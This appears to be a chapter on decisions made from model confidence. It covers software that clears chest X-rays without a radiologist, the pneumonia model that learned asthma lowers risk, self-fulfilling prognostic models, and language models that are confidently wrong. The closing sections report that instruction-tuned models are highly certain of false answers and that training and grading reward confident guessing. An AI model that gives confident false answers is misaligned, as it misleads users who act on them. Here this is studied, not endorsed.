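A patient with a normal report wants to know how many people with such a report are ill after all. That depends on the base rate. If a share b of patients are ill, the sensitivity is s and the specificity is q, the share of ill patients among those cleared is

b(1 − s) / (b(1 − s) + (1 − b)q).

The next table applies this to a system with 99% sensitivity and 40% specificity in two clinics with 1,000 patients each.

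| | 20% ill | 70% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 700 |
| Ill patients cleared | 2 | 7 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 320 | 120 |
| Share of cleared patients who are ill | 0.6% | 5.5% |

In both clinics, clearance divides the odds of illness by q/(1 − s), which is 40. The odds fall from 1:4 to 1:160 in the first clinic and from 7:3 to 7:120 in the second, leaving probabilities of illness of about 0.6% and 5.5%. If a missed illness is 100 times as bad as the cost of one reading, c/H is 1%, so on average clearing is justified in the first clinic but not in the second, even though both use the same software and threshold.

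In real evaluations too, software that misses a larger share of abnormal X-rays can be right more often when it clears one. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024), 64 of 522 X-rays were abnormal. The software missed 2 of the 64, a much larger share than ChestLink missed in Copenhagen. But only 2 of the 348 X-rays it cleared (0.6%) were abnormal. In Copenhagen, where nearly three-quarters of the patients had an abnormal X-ray, the figure was 7.7%.

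A low base rate can also make poor software look safe. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies of this kind of software, including an Indian study of about a million X-rays. The software in that study missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but only 0.1% of the X-rays it cleared were abnormal. Declaring every patient healthy would have been wrong for only 0.3% of them.

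### How many diseased cases a safety claim needs

None of the 19 critical X-rays in the Dutch study got past the software. As with a run of correctly labelled photographs, the upper bound on the miss rate u comes from setting (1 − u)^n equal to 5%, where n is now the number of diseased cases. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − u) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − u) is close to −u when u is small,

u ≈ 3/n.

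With no misses in 19 cases, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 15%, so the software could still miss one critical X-ray in seven. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, the software must read 300 diseased cases without a miss. A claim of below 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000. Normal X-rays don't count towards these numbers.

Such numbers are hard to reach when serious findings are rare. Critical X-rays made up 1.1% of the Dutch sample. At that rate, a hospital would need about 26,000 X-rays to get 300 critical ones, and 2.6 million to get 30,000. The eleven studies in the review by Vasilev and colleagues contain 2.9 million X-rays in total.

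Oxipit (2026) advertises that ChestLink can identify normal X-rays "with 99.9% sensitivity". In Copenhagen it missed one of 617 critical X-rays, or 0.16%, which is close to the advertised 0.1%. With one miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.7 divided by the number of cases, or 0.8% here. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 critical cases without a miss. ChestLink's sensitivity in Copenhagen for abnormalities of every kind was 99.1%, so the advertised figure makes sense only for a narrower class of findings.

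In very large studies, sampling error matters less than the quality of the labels. To support a claim of one miss in 10,000, a study needs reference readers who miss far fewer than that, but the Copenhagen reports missed 6.5% of critical X-rays. If the software and the reference reader miss the same tumour, the study counts the X-ray as correctly cleared.

### Approvals and practice in 2025 and 2026

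Moscow has gone furthest in letting software clear chest X-rays without a radiologist. The city's mayor announced that, from May 2024, software would report on outpatient clinics' chest X-rays without a doctor, according to India Education Diary's *Moscow Outpatient Departments to Implement AI X-ray Interpretation*. The mayor said that 99% of the screening images show no disease. HealthManagement (2026) reports that a national platform now offers the same service to other Russian regions.

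The review by Vasilev and colleagues includes a 2025 study of 575,549 Moscow X-rays, in which the software cleared 54.8%, missed 290 of about 260,000 abnormal ones (0.11%), and cut costs by 43.7%. These are by far the best results from routine practice, but several of the reviewers also wrote the Moscow study. The review's table shows no false alarms among the study's 315,201 normal X-rays, which is hard to believe of software tuned to refer anything doubtful to a radiologist. The reviewers had to reconstruct most of their counts from published percentages, so the zero may come from rounding. Only two of the eleven studies were prospective, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as low, yet they conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use.

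They also propose that two programs analyse each X-ray and that it be cleared only if both classify it as normal. They expect this to eliminate clinically significant errors. It would nearly eliminate them if the programs' errors were independent, since two programs that each miss 1% of abnormal X-rays would then both miss only 0.01%. But a faint tumour is hard for any program to detect, so the real figure will be higher. Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results*, warn that a bad choice of programs can also make the system less efficient.

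In the European Union, ChestLink has had a certificate for unsupervised use since 2022. The Swedish imaging company Sectra agreed in March 2026 to buy Oxipit, which makes ChestLink, and plans to seek approval in more markets (Sectra, 2026). In September 2026 the German company Vara announced the first European certificate for software that reports screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt it immediately.

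British law still forbids software from clearing chest X-rays on its own, because the rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign every report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, 2026). The chest X-ray software that Queen Victoria Hospital (2026) introduced in August only supports the staff who write the reports. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has given a "breakthrough" designation to software that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up the agency's review but is not an approval.

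### Whether clearing X-rays helps patients

The strongest reason to use such systems is the delay in reading X-rays. Nash and colleagues put the shortage of radiologists in the United Kingdom at 30%, and cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. A tumour on one of those X-rays goes untreated while the X-ray waits, just as it would if it had been missed. In a prospective study from Singapore that Vasilev and colleagues include, the software's result was ready an average of almost 14 hours before the radiologist's report.

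Supporters also point out that radiologists miss abnormalities. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with the finished reports, and the hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant findings, mostly lung nodules, that were missing from the reports. The true number was probably higher, because the radiologists reviewed only cases that the software and an outside radiologist had picked out.

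Human misses are a weaker argument for clearing X-rays than they seem, though. Clearing X-rays in Copenhagen wouldn't have prevented the hundreds of misses that the comparison of 99.1% with 72.3% suggests, because nearly all the abnormal X-rays that radiologists overlooked would have gone back to radiologists, who could overlook them again. Ten of the 130 cleared X-rays were abnormal and would have gone unreported, and a radiologist might have caught some of them. Clearing therefore can't reduce the number of misses, and here could have added at most ten, unless radiologists read the remaining X-rays better because they have more time or know that the software didn't clear them.

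In the second Copenhagen study, the software at 99.9% sensitivity would have cleared 180 X-rays with one miss, a faint rib fracture that was also missing from the radiologist's report. At 98.0% sensitivity, it would have cleared an X-ray with a tumour that the radiologist had noticed and sent for a CT scan.

Software that clears a given share of X-rays also saves a smaller share of radiologists' reading time, because, as Schalekamp and colleagues note, radiologists read normal X-rays faster than abnormal ones. Nash and colleagues add that the remaining work would be harder and more tiring, and that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may become less sure of what one looks like. They suggest leaving some normal X-rays for radiologists to read.

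### When high confidence supports safety

A hospital can reasonably clear an X-ray on the basis of high confidence if it knows how often equally confident clearances have been wrong among similar patients, and how serious those errors were. Outpatients and screening participants are the best candidates, because few of them are ill and many can be cleared. In the first Copenhagen study, ChestLink cleared 11.6% of outpatients' X-rays, according to RSNA (2023), compared with about 8% overall.

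The hospital also has to know what the software's makers and testers mean by "normal", because Nash and colleagues find no agreed definition. Grades of severity vary even more. Plesner and colleagues' first study classed 40% of all X-rays as critical, while Schalekamp and colleagues classed 1.1% as critical, so the two studies' sensitivities for "critical" findings can't be compared. Some studies have found lower sensitivity in ethnic minorities, which an overall figure would not reveal.

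The software's performance can change when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine or starts to see different patients. *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, an account of ChestLink's launch, describes how Oxipit tested the software on a clinic's own X-rays before letting it report alone. Once it does, radiologists no longer see the X-rays it clears, so they can't notice its mistakes in the course of their work. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of the cleared X-rays.

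Such an audit catches large failures more easily than small ones. Suppose a hospital clears 10,000 X-rays a year and re-reads 500 of them. If 0.2% of the cleared X-rays contain a serious finding, 20 patients a year get a false all-clear, but the audit has a 37% chance of finding none of them. Vara's monitoring system therefore also tracks signals available for every case, such as changes in equipment and the share of women called back for more tests. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at the clinic go back to reading every image. A sudden jump in the share of cleared images would show up within days, long before anyone could count the missed cancers.

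Even a correct clearance applies only to the image. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT scan after a normal chest X-ray.

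## Correct predictions that lead to harmful treatment

A patient's survival depends partly on treatment, and doctors may choose the treatment because of a prediction. A model can therefore give an accurate probability of death and still lead doctors to a harmful decision, because the probability describes patients who received different care from what the doctors then choose.

### The pneumonia model

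In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and safer for them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the team also trained a program that produced readable rules. According to one rule, a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

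Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients. They usually went straight into intensive care, where the treatment was apparently effective enough to cause the difference.

The accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. A common measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Researchers calculate the AUC on patients they held back from training, but these patients had received the same kind of care as those in the training data. The asthma patients among them had also gone to intensive care, so a model that rated them as low risk was correct. Removing the asthma rule would probably have lowered its AUC slightly.

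As a made-up example, suppose 5% of asthma patients die if they go to intensive care and 20% die if they stay at home, and hospitals send home anyone whose predicted risk of death is below 6%. If the hospitals' past asthma patients all went to intensive care, a model trained on their records will predict a 5% risk for new ones, with 95% confidence that they will survive. This prediction is calibrated, and with enough patients in the records, its uncertainty interval would be narrow. But if hospitals send 1,000 asthma patients home because of it, 200 will die instead of 50.

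The mistake is in the value used for p in p × H. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs the probability that the patient will die if sent home, but the model estimates the probability of death under the care that similar patients received. This problem didn't arise with the parcels, because clearing a parcel doesn't change its contents.

The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. It could have corrected the asthma pattern but had no good way to find similar patterns. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that the researchers could easily change.

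### What a readable model reveals

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.9% of whom had died. Like the logistic regression for heart attacks, it adds up a contribution from each characteristic, but each contribution can follow a curve of any shape. It also adds contributions from ten pairs of characteristics. A doctor can see every contribution on a graph. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so making the model readable didn't reduce its accuracy in this case.

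The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier and more aggressive care. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff entered a zero whenever it was normal. The predicted risk also jumped at about 86 years of age, perhaps because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. Caruana wrote in the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), that jumps at round numbers are "almost always due to human/social/policy effects".

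Caruana argues in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that deleting asthma from the data would not solve the problem. The records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a retrained model could learn much of the same pattern from those. Caruana prefers to keep asthma in the data during training and edit its contribution afterwards. This removes the dangerous rule, but the records contain too little data to estimate the correct contribution if few of the asthma patients stayed at home.

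Inspection also works only if someone notices that a graph looks wrong. Asthma stood out because it seemed to protect people. If good treatment had only halved the danger from some other disease, the graph would still show that disease raising the risk, so it would look plausible even though it understated the danger of staying at home.

Even the explanation for the asthma pattern is partly a guess. In Caruana's account, the doctors said asthma patients probably went straight to hospital or intensive care, and probably also sought help sooner. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a later study of severe sepsis in intensive care, found that patients with stable asthma had a 35% lower death rate over 28 days than those without it. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* combined Spanish studies of COVID-19 and also found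 lower odds of death for patients with asthma, by 22%. Admission to intensive care can't explain the sepsis result, since all those patients were there, so it may not fully explain the pneumonia result either. But neither study shows how asthma patients with pneumonia would do at home, which a doctor would need to know before sending them there.

### When harm makes a model look better

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model whose use harms patients can become better at separating those who survive from those who die. A hospital that keeps testing a model after introducing it therefore can't rely on a loss of accuracy to reveal harm.

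In one example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who still get radiotherapy are the ones who don't benefit from it.

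The proof covers a deliberately simple setting. Patients differ in one characteristic with two values, such as fast or slow growth. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. Two definitions then apply:

- The model is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after its introduction is at least as high as before.
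- The model is *harmful* if outcomes become worse for at least one group.

When doctors use a model to reserve treatment for patients with good prospects, the model is self-fulfilling if the treatment doesn't reduce survival among patients with either good or poor prospects. Using the model is harmful if doctors withdraw the treatment from a group that it helps. Both conditions are met when doctors stop giving a beneficial treatment to the patients with the worst prospects. Neither condition depends on the model's original accuracy, so making the model more accurate doesn't protect patients from this harm.

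In an invented example, a cancer centre has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing tumours. Treatment raises the chance of survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours. Patients with slow-growing tumours have a 60% chance with or without it. The centre has treated everyone so far, so its model correctly predicts 40% and 60%. The centre now withholds treatment from anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%.

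| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| All survivors | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Error rate | 40% | 30% |

Twenty more patients die under the new rule, yet both the AUC and the error rate improve. With two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of the dead who had fast-growing ones. Both shares were 60% at first. Under the new rule they are 60 of 80 survivors (75%) and 80 of 120 dead (67%), so the AUC rises from 60% to 71%. The error rate falls because the label "will die" is now right for 80 of the patients with fast-growing tumours instead of 60.

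A rising AUC can also be a good sign. If the centre had previously treated no one and now treated only patients with good prospects, a rise would mean that those patients were living longer. Interpreting the change requires knowing who received treatment before, who receives it now, and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

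### Calibration before and after

A calibration check would have revealed the harm in this example, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their setting, a model can pass such a check both before and after its introduction only if each group gets either the same treatment as before or a different treatment that doesn't change the outcome. They conclude that a model that passes both times is useless for treatment decisions.

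Part of this also holds beyond their simple setting. If a model is calibrated both before and after, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival must survive each time, and the same is true at every other probability. So if the mix of patients hasn't changed, overall survival can't have changed either, however many characteristics the model uses.

"Useless" goes too far, though, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the centre had reversed its rule and treated only patients whose predicted survival was below 50%. Survival would have stayed at 40% and 60%, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, but 100 patients with slow-growing tumours would have avoided the side effects of a therapy that wasn't helping them.

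The proof in the paper's 2023 preprint also requires each predicted probability to apply to only one kind of patient. If a model gives the same probability to different kinds, gains and losses can cancel out. For example, a model might predict 40% survival for two groups of 100 treated patients, and stopping treatment might lower survival to 20% in one group and raise it to 60% in the other. Average survival is still 40%, so the check does not detect the 20 additional deaths in the first group. Real checks also have limited data. Among 100 patients, chance alone can easily shift the observed survival rate by five percentage points, enough to hide a real loss of that size.

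Poor calibration can also be a sign that a model is helping patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If staff prevent this with fluids and hydrocortisone, the model appears to overestimate the risk. A hospital that dropped the model for this reason would lose useful warnings.

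The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data, but this can make a harmful rule harder to detect. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital doesn't offer ECMO below 10%. The patient dies without it, as do others like them, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This can help only while some of these patients still receive ECMO.

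### Evidence from cardiac arrest

These examples are hypothetical, but doctors' predictions offer some real evidence. After a cardiac arrest, many patients die because doctors expect a poor outcome and withdraw life support, so no one can observe whether they would have recovered. For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), 38 experts reviewed 1,431 deaths at one centre. Most followed the withdrawal of life support, and the rest were from organ failure or another arrest. In 64% of cases, at least one of the three or four experts reviewing the case thought that continued support would have given the patient at least a 1% chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive. All the reviewers thought so in 16% of cases. At least one reviewer put the chance at 5% or more in 31% of cases, and all of them did in 5%.

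The experts gave these opinions knowing that the patients had died. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) instead followed 101 German patients who were still in a coma after three days and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. No patient with two or more unfavourable test results had a good outcome a year later. This suggests that doctors' worst predictions are often right for reasons other than their own decisions. But only 33 patients had a good outcome, so by the 3/n rule the tests could still wrongly predict a bad outcome for up to about 9% of patients who would have a good one. Doctors also knew the test results, so the study doesn't completely rule out a self-fulfilling effect.

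### Predicting the outcome of each action

The remedy is to estimate a separate probability for each possible action, which statisticians call *prediction under interventions*. Let p₀ be the probability of a bad outcome without treatment and p₁ the probability with it. If the outcome causes harm H and the treatment costs c, including its side effects, treating is the better choice when

(p₀ − p₁) × H > c.

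In the example, treatment lowers the probability of death by 20 percentage points, from 80% to 60%, for patients with fast-growing tumours. For patients with slow-growing tumours, the probability is 40% with or without treatment. The treatment is therefore worth giving to patients with fast-growing tumours if c is less than a fifth of H, and is never worth giving to the others.

The threshold for parcels, c/(rH), is the special case in which p₀ − p₁ equals rp. The share of dangerous parcels that an inspector finds, r, was the same for every parcel, so checking always prevented the most harm where p was highest. Treatment prevents a quarter of the deaths from fast-growing tumours and none of the deaths from slow-growing ones, so the probability of death alone doesn't show who will benefit.

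Estimating both probabilities is difficult because each patient receives only one of the treatments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore calls missing data inevitable in this kind of prediction. Changing the treatment entry in an ordinary model doesn't show what would happen under the other treatment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. The model gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 11%, but stopping the medication would not make her safer. People who take it are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include.

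Training only on treated patients doesn't help either, because doctors chose those patients for a reason. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted survival on ECMO. All 58 used only patients who had received it, although 11 stated that their main aim was to help decide who should receive it.

Ordinary medical records can be enough to estimate a treatment's effect if they include every important factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, though no one can confirm this from the records alone. They must also show when each treatment started and stopped, and what the patient's characteristics were before the decision. Some patients of every kind must have received each option, which may not have been true of pneumonia patients with asthma.

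A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments at random, so that the treated and untreated patients are alike on average at the start. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients that doctors see, and participants may stop taking the treatment. Researchers therefore sometimes combine trial data with ordinary patient records.

Good estimates of p₀ and p₁ don't guarantee that patients will do better once doctors have the model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, point out that doctors may override a recommendation and that patients may not receive the treatment their doctor intended. Two hospitals could override equally often but get different results if one does so for high-risk patients and the other for low-risk ones. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend trials that give the model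 to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are the best test, but warn that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

### Whether a rough estimate of the effect is better

Since treatment effects are harder to estimate than outcomes, a good prediction of the outcome might still be the better guide to whom to treat. The evidence is mixed. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) tested both approaches on five datasets. When the aim was to maximize total benefit, choosing people by their estimated effect did at least as well as choosing those at highest risk, even when the effect estimates were quite badly biased. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) studied reminders for students to renew their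 financial aid. Prioritizing the students who seemed least likely to apply was counterproductive.

*When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (2022) defends ordinary predictions and cites a financial-aid experiment in which a simple model based on them did better than a method that estimated effects for different kinds of people. Suppose a reminder adds 0.5 to every student's L, the number that logistic regression turns into a probability. This raises a 50% chance of applying to 62%, but a 5% chance to only 8%. The reminder helps most when a student's chance is near 50%. A planner who knows this can use ordinary predictions to find those students, but needs some evidence about the effect to know that it follows this pattern.

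### Where an ordinary prediction is enough

Many predictions don't need causal methods. Caruana notes that the pneumonia model with its asthma rule would suit an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get. Balcarcel and colleagues also think that a model used only to estimate risk may not need causal methods. Sometimes p₀, the probability of a bad outcome without treatment, is enough for a treatment decision, because there is little for a treatment to prevent if p₀ is very low. Satellite collision warnings already use p₀, since the calculation assumes that the satellite stays on its course.

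The danger is also smaller when doctors use a model to add a treatment that helps everyone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of cholesterol-lowering drugs, which doctors expect to benefit all patients, and those at high risk most. Giving them to high-risk patients who previously went without should harm no one, even though the model's AUC will probably fall. Withholding them from patients below the threshold can still cause harm. British doctors use QRISK3 when deciding whether to prescribe statins, but some of the people in its training data started taking statins during the study. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a patient's predicted risk may therefore be low partly because similar patients took the drug that the doctor is about to withhold.

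A model built for a harmless purpose can also end up guiding decisions. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a study of COVID-19 deaths among more than 17 million British adults, in which smokers appeared to be at lower risk of dying from the disease. One likely reason is that the model adjusted for lung disease, which smoking causes. The researchers warned against interpreting the result as causal, but policymakers at first took it to mean that smoking protects people. France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield people at high risk.

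## Language models that are certain of false answers

The pneumonia model gave accurate probabilities, but the doctors needed the probability of something else. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a similar problem. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step they compute a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities describe how a text is likely to continue, but someone who acts on the answer needs to know how likely it is to be true.

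Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a *hallucination*. A common safeguard is to withhold answers when the model's confidence is low. This catches many hallucinations but misses the substantial minority that come with high confidence.

### Four measures of confidence

The simplest measure of a language model's confidence is the probability of its answer's first token, which comes from the same softmax function that image classifiers use. Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev* that turning a token's probability into the probability of a decision takes a further step. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "The" 0.45, because it might begin "The capital is Paris". It will almost certainly name Paris, but the probability of the first token is only 0.5. The measure can also be too high. If a model starts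 an answer with "New" at 0.98 and is then equally likely to continue with "York" or "Jersey", each of those answers has a probability of only 0.49.

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens fixes the second fault, since "New York" then gets 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.49. But the product is the probability of only one exact wording. Brom and Weigang (2026) note in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that when a language model chooses from a list of options, the options' probabilities can add up to less than one, because the model also gives some probability to other texts.

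The gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens shows whether the second was nearly as likely as the first. If the top token has a probability of 0.5, the gap is 0.05 when the next token is at 0.45 and 0.48 when it is at 0.02. In the Paris example the gap is small, although both tokens lead to the same answer.

*Semantic entropy* gets around differences in wording. The model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. In the simplest version, if q_i is the share of answers in group i,

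entropy = −Σ q_i × ln q_i.

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, a nine-to-one split between two meanings has 0.33, and an even split has 0.69. Calculating the entropy takes several runs per question, and it measures only how repeatable the answer is, so a model that gives the same false answer ten times also has an entropy of 0.

The last option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even when the company that runs the model doesn't reveal token probabilities, but the percentage is generated text. In a preregistered study, Michael, Benshushan and colleagues (2026) found that language models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The excess was largest on difficult tests, and on easy ones the models were substantially underconfident. Lowering all the percentages to correct for overconfidence would therefore make the underconfidence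 on easy tests worse.

### Language models used as classifiers

The percentage confidence a model states refers to the answer it chose, so Sun and colleagues convert it into the probability of "yes" before using it to classify. Suppose a moderator wants to review every message with more than a 10% chance of being a threat. A message that the model calls harmless with 85% confidence has a 15% chance of being a threat, so it needs review. A moderator who reviewed only answers below 80% confidence would miss it.

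After conversion, the stated percentages ranked cases well, averaging 0.80 across 25 model-benchmark pairs on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. But the percentages were coarse. The typical pair had only six usable thresholds, and more than half of the cases had the same confidence level.

Asking for confidence to three decimal places added noise and made the ranking worse in all six pairings that Sun and colleagues tried. For GPT-4o-mini on biomedical questions, the ranking measure fell from 0.936 to 0.580. A random ranking would have scored at least 0.62.

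Sun and colleagues compared seven ways of building a score and tested the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No" on the two models for which these were available. Most of those probabilities were above 0.99. Temperature scaling spread them out without changing their order, which helped only where the software offered a limited set of thresholds.

Another approach is to ask the model ten narrower questions and combine the answers with logistic regression. This typically produced 228 levels of confidence instead of six, but ranked cases better than the plain stated percentage in only 4 of the 25 pairings. Asking ten paraphrases of the original question did better in 9. Weak models improved the most, and strong ones often got worse.

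A more fine-grained score can still be wrong. For each of two sentence pairs, GPT-4o-mini gave an 85% probability that the second sentence does not follow from the first. The ten-question method lowered these probabilities to 9% and 13%, which corrected an error for the first pair but created a confident error for the second.

### Certain errors on questions a model can answer

A model may be certain of a false answer because it never learned the true one, or because it learned a false one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors made with certainty that neither of these causes explains. They tested models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families on two large collections of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

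The researchers first had each model answer every question six times, once with the most probable token at each step and five times with some randomness. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly every time, then put each one into a slightly different prompt. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students, Alice and Bob, take a hard test they only need to pass, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes. Both prompts included an example question with its correct answer.

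Some of the answers were now wrong. Simhi and colleagues discarded doubtful cases, such as synonyms and near-identical spellings, which removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they looked for the threshold that minimized the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it.

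Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above that threshold. Simhi and colleagues set the threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This made it stricter than one set on the natural mix of answers, in which errors are rare, so fewer errors were above it.

*Instruction-tuned* models, which developers train further to follow users' requests, were more certain of their errors. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the basic Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was as certain of its errors as one with 9 billion, or slightly more so.

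Mistral's high-certainty errors on TriviaQA overlapped between the two prompts more than chance would explain. Of all such errors under either prompt, judged by token probability, 28% occurred under both, compared with 5% for random samples of its errors of the same size. Simhi and colleagues also tested three methods that decline to answer when certainty is low, and all three still missed many of the errors.

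The range of 10% to 40% is the share of errors that were certain, but an operator wants to know the share of certain answers that are errors. In later tests by the same group, Mistral wrongly answered about 5% of the TriviaQA questions that it had previously answered correctly, and about 18% of those errors were certain. Suppose that 70% of its correct answers were also certain. Out of 10,000 such questions, Mistral would give 500 wrong answers, 90 of them certain, and 9,500 correct answers, 6,650 of them certain. About 1.3% of its certain answers would then be wrong, compared with 5% of all its answers.

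So certainty is informative. But raising the threshold far enough to remove the last 90 errors would also remove many correct answers, and whether a 1.3% chance of error is acceptable depends on how much harm an error would do. The calculation also leaves out questions that the model could never answer, and the model will be certain of some of its wrong answers to those too. In the later tests, such questions made up about 30% of TriviaQA and more than 60% of Natural Questions.

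### Detecting errors from a model's internal activity

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) later tested more ordinary prompts, such as requests for help and instructions to be clear and accurate. On questions the model could answer, it was certain of its answer in between 9% and 43% of its errors. Even a request for truthfulness could cause mistakes. A Llama model that had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

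Answering correctly six times doesn't prove that a model has stored the fact, so Simhi and colleagues checked by changing the model's internal activity. They calculated the average difference between its activity during correct and false answers, and added that difference to its activity while it was answering. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on TriviaQA questions that the model had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% on questions it had always got wrong. The correct answer was apparently more available to the model in the first group.

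The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input and predict whether its answer is wrong. Asking the model to reflect on its answer caught the smallest share of the errors it made with certainty, methods based on certainty caught somewhat more, and probes caught the most. A probe trained on extra examples of these errors beat the existing methods by 1% to 5%, but still missed some.

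This comparison puts methods based on certainty at a disadvantage, because the errors were selected for being certain. It still shows that the model's internal activity contains information about errors that its output probabilities lack. Using that information requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial services don't have. It also requires labelled errors from that particular model, since a probe trained on a general set of errors worked less well.

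### Why training and grading reward confident guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both stages of training. In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The capital of France appears in those documents many thousands of times, but an ordinary person's birthday may appear in a single obituary or not at all.

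Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false answers about at least roughly 20% of birthdays. Their argument uses Alan Turing's method of estimating the chance that the next observation will be new from the share of past observations that occurred only once. By this estimate, about a fifth of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data. Because birthdays follow no pattern, nearly any date the model gives for these people will be wrong.

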